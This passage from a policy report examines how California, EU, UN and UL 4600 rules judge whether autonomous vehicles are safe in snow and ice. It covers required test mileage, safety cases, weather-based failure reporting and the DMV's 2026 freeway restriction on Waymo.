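California's definition of an ODD includes environmental restrictions, so a company that lists snow in its ODD presumably has to drive some of its test miles in snow, but the rules do not specify how many. Suppose a company applies to carry passengers around Lake Tahoe, and 8% of its 50,000 supervised miles are in snow. If those 4,000 snow miles are crash-free, the upper limit on its injury crash rate in snow is 750 per million miles, about 100 times the human benchmark of 7.1 used earlier for snow in Minneapolis.

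The requirement is even weaker for a company that already has a driverless testing permit excluding snow. To remove that restriction, the company must drive 25,000 supervised miles throughout the ODD, again with no minimum in snow. Twenty cars each driving 100 miles a day would finish in less than two weeks, and a single snowfall during that time might be enough to satisfy the wording.

Before a car reaches public roads, California requires the company to test it under controlled conditions that simulate each intended operational design domain (ODD) as closely as practicable. A company whose ODD includes snow therefore cannot skip snow testing entirely, but it chooses the tests and judges whether the results are good enough.

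Trucks can complete up to 400,000 of each required 500,000 test miles in other states if the operational design domain (ODD) there is the same or comparable. California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* (2026) lists climate among the features that make two ODDs comparable. Aurora's Texas miles could reasonably support an application to cross the Californian desert, but would be poor support for one to cross the Sierra Nevada in January.

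### Declared limits and the safety case in California

A company must tell California which weather its vehicles cannot handle and how they recognise it. It must also certify that it designed them to be incapable of driving autonomously outside their operational design domain (ODD). This certification holds only if the vehicles can recognise where their ODD ends, which Waymo's cars did not do reliably in floods. The rules do not require a measurement of how often the vehicles fail to recognise bad weather.

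Another rule could help when that recognition fails. Since July 2026, companies have had to direct their fleets away from an area within two minutes of receiving an emergency official's message. This would help with a flood from a burst water main, for example, once an official knew about it.

The company must also submit a description of its safety case. In its *Initial Statement of Reasons* (2025), the department said it would check the safety case for completeness when a company applied and refer to it when investigating incidents. A complete safety case can still contain weak evidence about ice. The final rules allow the department to consult outside experts, but companies describe their evidence instead of submitting all of it.

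The department has wide discretion over what counts as enough evidence. Before it allows public service, it must be satisfied that the vehicles pose no "unreasonable risk", a term the rules don't define, as Inside Global Tech points out. It could reject an application with too little evidence about snow, but a company cannot tell from the rules how much it needs.

In comments on the draft rules, the company LiveRoad Analytics asked the California DMV to require weather forecasting and real-time monitoring in automated vehicles, and to record cases in which the vehicles outperformed human drivers in bad weather. The DMV declined, saying that it regulates performance and does not prescribe particular sensing or design features. That is a good reason not to require a particular forecasting system, but a weaker reason not to collect results by weather, because those results measure performance.

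The state's new data reports will help only partly. Companies must report each system failure that makes the operator take over during a supervised test, including the time, coordinates and cause. The listed causes include weather and road surface. An assessor could match each failure to weather records. But permit applications require only each vehicle's total miles, which is not enough to calculate a failure rate for rain or snow.

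California also stopped requiring companies to report every disengagement (each time the ADS stops driving) because many were routine or precautionary. The change removes much uninformative data, but it may also hide winter problems. If an operator takes over at the top of an icy hill because they do not trust the car to get down safely, the company may not have to report it. A fleet could have people drive through every snowstorm and still report very few failures in snow.

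### Approval before sale in Europe

The European Union requires approval of an automated vehicle's design before sale. Under Regulation 2022/1426, the manufacturer declares the operational design domain (ODD), the conditions in which the vehicle is designed to drive itself. A national authority then audits the manufacturer's safety analysis and has the vehicle tested on tracks and roads. The manufacturer needs evidence that the vehicle can drive in snow if the ODD includes it. Even if the ODD excludes snow, the vehicle must recognise when it is leaving the ODD and respond safely.

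The regulation sets an indicative target of no more than one death per 10 million hours of operation. By the same calculation as for crashes per mile, a manufacturer would need about 30 million hours without a death to show with 95% confidence that its vehicles met the target. At an average of 25 mph, that is 750 million miles. No manufacturer could drive that far before approval, so the authority has to rely mainly on the analysis and on tests of particular situations. How well it assesses safety in snow therefore depends on which winter situations those tests include.

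A United Nations working party agreed a draft regulation on automated driving systems in January 2026. The draft takes a similar approach, with an audited safety case, tests and reports from vehicles in service. UN type-approval regulations do not apply in the United States, so they would not require a company to produce this kind of evidence in Minneapolis, though the company could still use it.

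### What UL 4600 requires for untested conditions

UL 4600 is a voluntary American standard for the safety cases of autonomous products, first published in 2020. Koopman led the drafting. The standard requires an independent assessor to check the developer's safety case, but it sets no minimum mileage or list of tests to pass.

For weather that the developer has not tested, the safety case has to cover three things:

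1. The description of the ODD is complete enough that the vehicle will seldom meet conditions nobody considered.
2. The vehicle can detect that it is leaving the ODD, even if the change is sudden, and respond safely.
3. The developer monitors the vehicles in service for signs that an assumption in the safety case is wrong.

The standard calls the measurements used for this monitoring "safety performance indicators." Suppose a company's safety case for Minneapolis assumes that pausing service when ice is forecast will limit its cars to two encounters with ice per million miles. The number of encounters would then be a suitable indicator. If the cars meet ice nine times in their first million miles, the assumption is almost certainly wrong, and the company has to revise its argument even if none of the cars crashed.

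UL 4600 addresses untested weather much more directly than a mileage requirement does. Its main drawback is that it relies on the assessor's judgement. Two assessors could reasonably disagree about whether a simulation of black ice is good enough, but they would rarely disagree about whether a fleet had driven 50,000 miles. California does not require UL 4600 by name. Its DMV says that no single safety standard covers autonomous driving systems, so companies must explain which standards they used.

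### The argument over fixed mileage

A fixed mileage requirement is easy to check and applies equally to every company. It also ensures that the vehicles drive in some real traffic, including situations engineers did not think to simulate. But companies can complete the miles in easy conditions. Twenty cars driving 100 miles a day could complete California's first 50,000 miles in 25 dry days in July.

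Aurora told the California DMV that mileage is not a reliable indicator of whether an automated driving system can operate safely in its operational design domain (ODD), and that the safety case provides that evidence. It wanted mileage requirements to apply only to major expansions of the ODD. Aurora has a commercial interest in driving fewer required miles, but it is right that total mileage is weak evidence of safety in any one condition. The department agreed that the safety case is critical and also kept the mileage requirement.

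Keeping some required driving makes sense, because a company could otherwise base its whole safety case for snow on a simulator with the wrong friction coefficient. The requirement would be more useful if it specified a minimum number of miles and of separate snowfalls for each kind of winter weather in the ODD.

The objection to such a rule is that it would take a long time to meet. In the Minneapolis example, the cars would have to drive about 424,000 miles in snow without a crash to show that they are no worse than human drivers in snow. A fleet of 100 cars, each driving 100 miles a day with 8% of those miles in snow, would need about 530 days. A smaller minimum would be quicker to meet but would leave more uncertainty.

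Delay can also cause injuries if the service is safer than the human drivers it would replace. Suppose robotaxis would replace 50 million miles of human driving a year in Minneapolis, 4 million of them in snow. Under the earlier assumptions, human drivers have about 3.5 injury crashes per million miles outside snow, and robotaxis have 0.67. Delaying the whole service for a year would then mean about 130 more injury crashes outside snow.

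Delaying only the snow service does much less harm. A year's delay means about 14 more injury crashes if the cars would have half the human crash rate in snow, but it prevents about 52 if their rate in snow is 20 per million miles. If those are the only two possibilities, waiting is better when the higher rate has more than about a 22% chance of being right. This assumes that passengers would otherwise travel by car with a human driver in the same snow.

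A regulator that demands proof of safety in every kind of weather before allowing any service could therefore do more harm than good. It can avoid most of that harm by allowing service on dry and wet streets while companies gather evidence about snow. Requiring companies to report their miles and failures by weather would give them little extra work, because they already have the driving logs.

### Limiting a permit by condition

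California has shown that a regulator can withdraw permission for one kind of driving and still allow the rest. Potter (2026) reports in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that the state's DMV added a freeway restriction to Waymo's deployment permit on 11 November 2026. Three of Waymo's cars had entered a closed construction zone on Route 101 on 5 November. The next day, another tried to pass police cars that were slowing traffic on Interstate 280.

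Waymo said the construction-zone incident involved no injuries or collisions, and the Los Angeles Times analysis in *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026) found that the company's crash rate per mile was falling. The DMV did not need a higher crash rate to act, because its rules allow an immediate restriction for an "imminent hazard", meaning that a severe injury is substantially likely if the driving continues during an investigation.

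The California DMV said the new incidents happened even though Waymo had made corrections after similar ones in May, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*. To get the freeway restriction lifted, Waymo must provide evidence that its cars can detect and respond to construction zones and emergency vehicles, and another million uneventful miles on city streets would not supply that evidence.

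WFTV's *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on US freeways* (2026) reported that Koopman approved of the restriction, calling it "more of a firm hand than we've seen before." Billy Riggs of the University of San Francisco said that automated vehicles remain safer than human drivers but often fail to understand context, which is compatible with Koopman's view.

California's testing rules allow the Department of Motor Vehicles to restrict testing by weather as well as by road type. If a company's test cars slid through several icy junctions without hitting anyone, the department could bar them from driving on ice and let them continue on dry streets. It could then require evidence gathered on ice before lifting the restriction.

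California's authority applies only within the state, however. Waymo also stopped freeway rides in Phoenix, Miami and Austin, but California could not have required it to do so.
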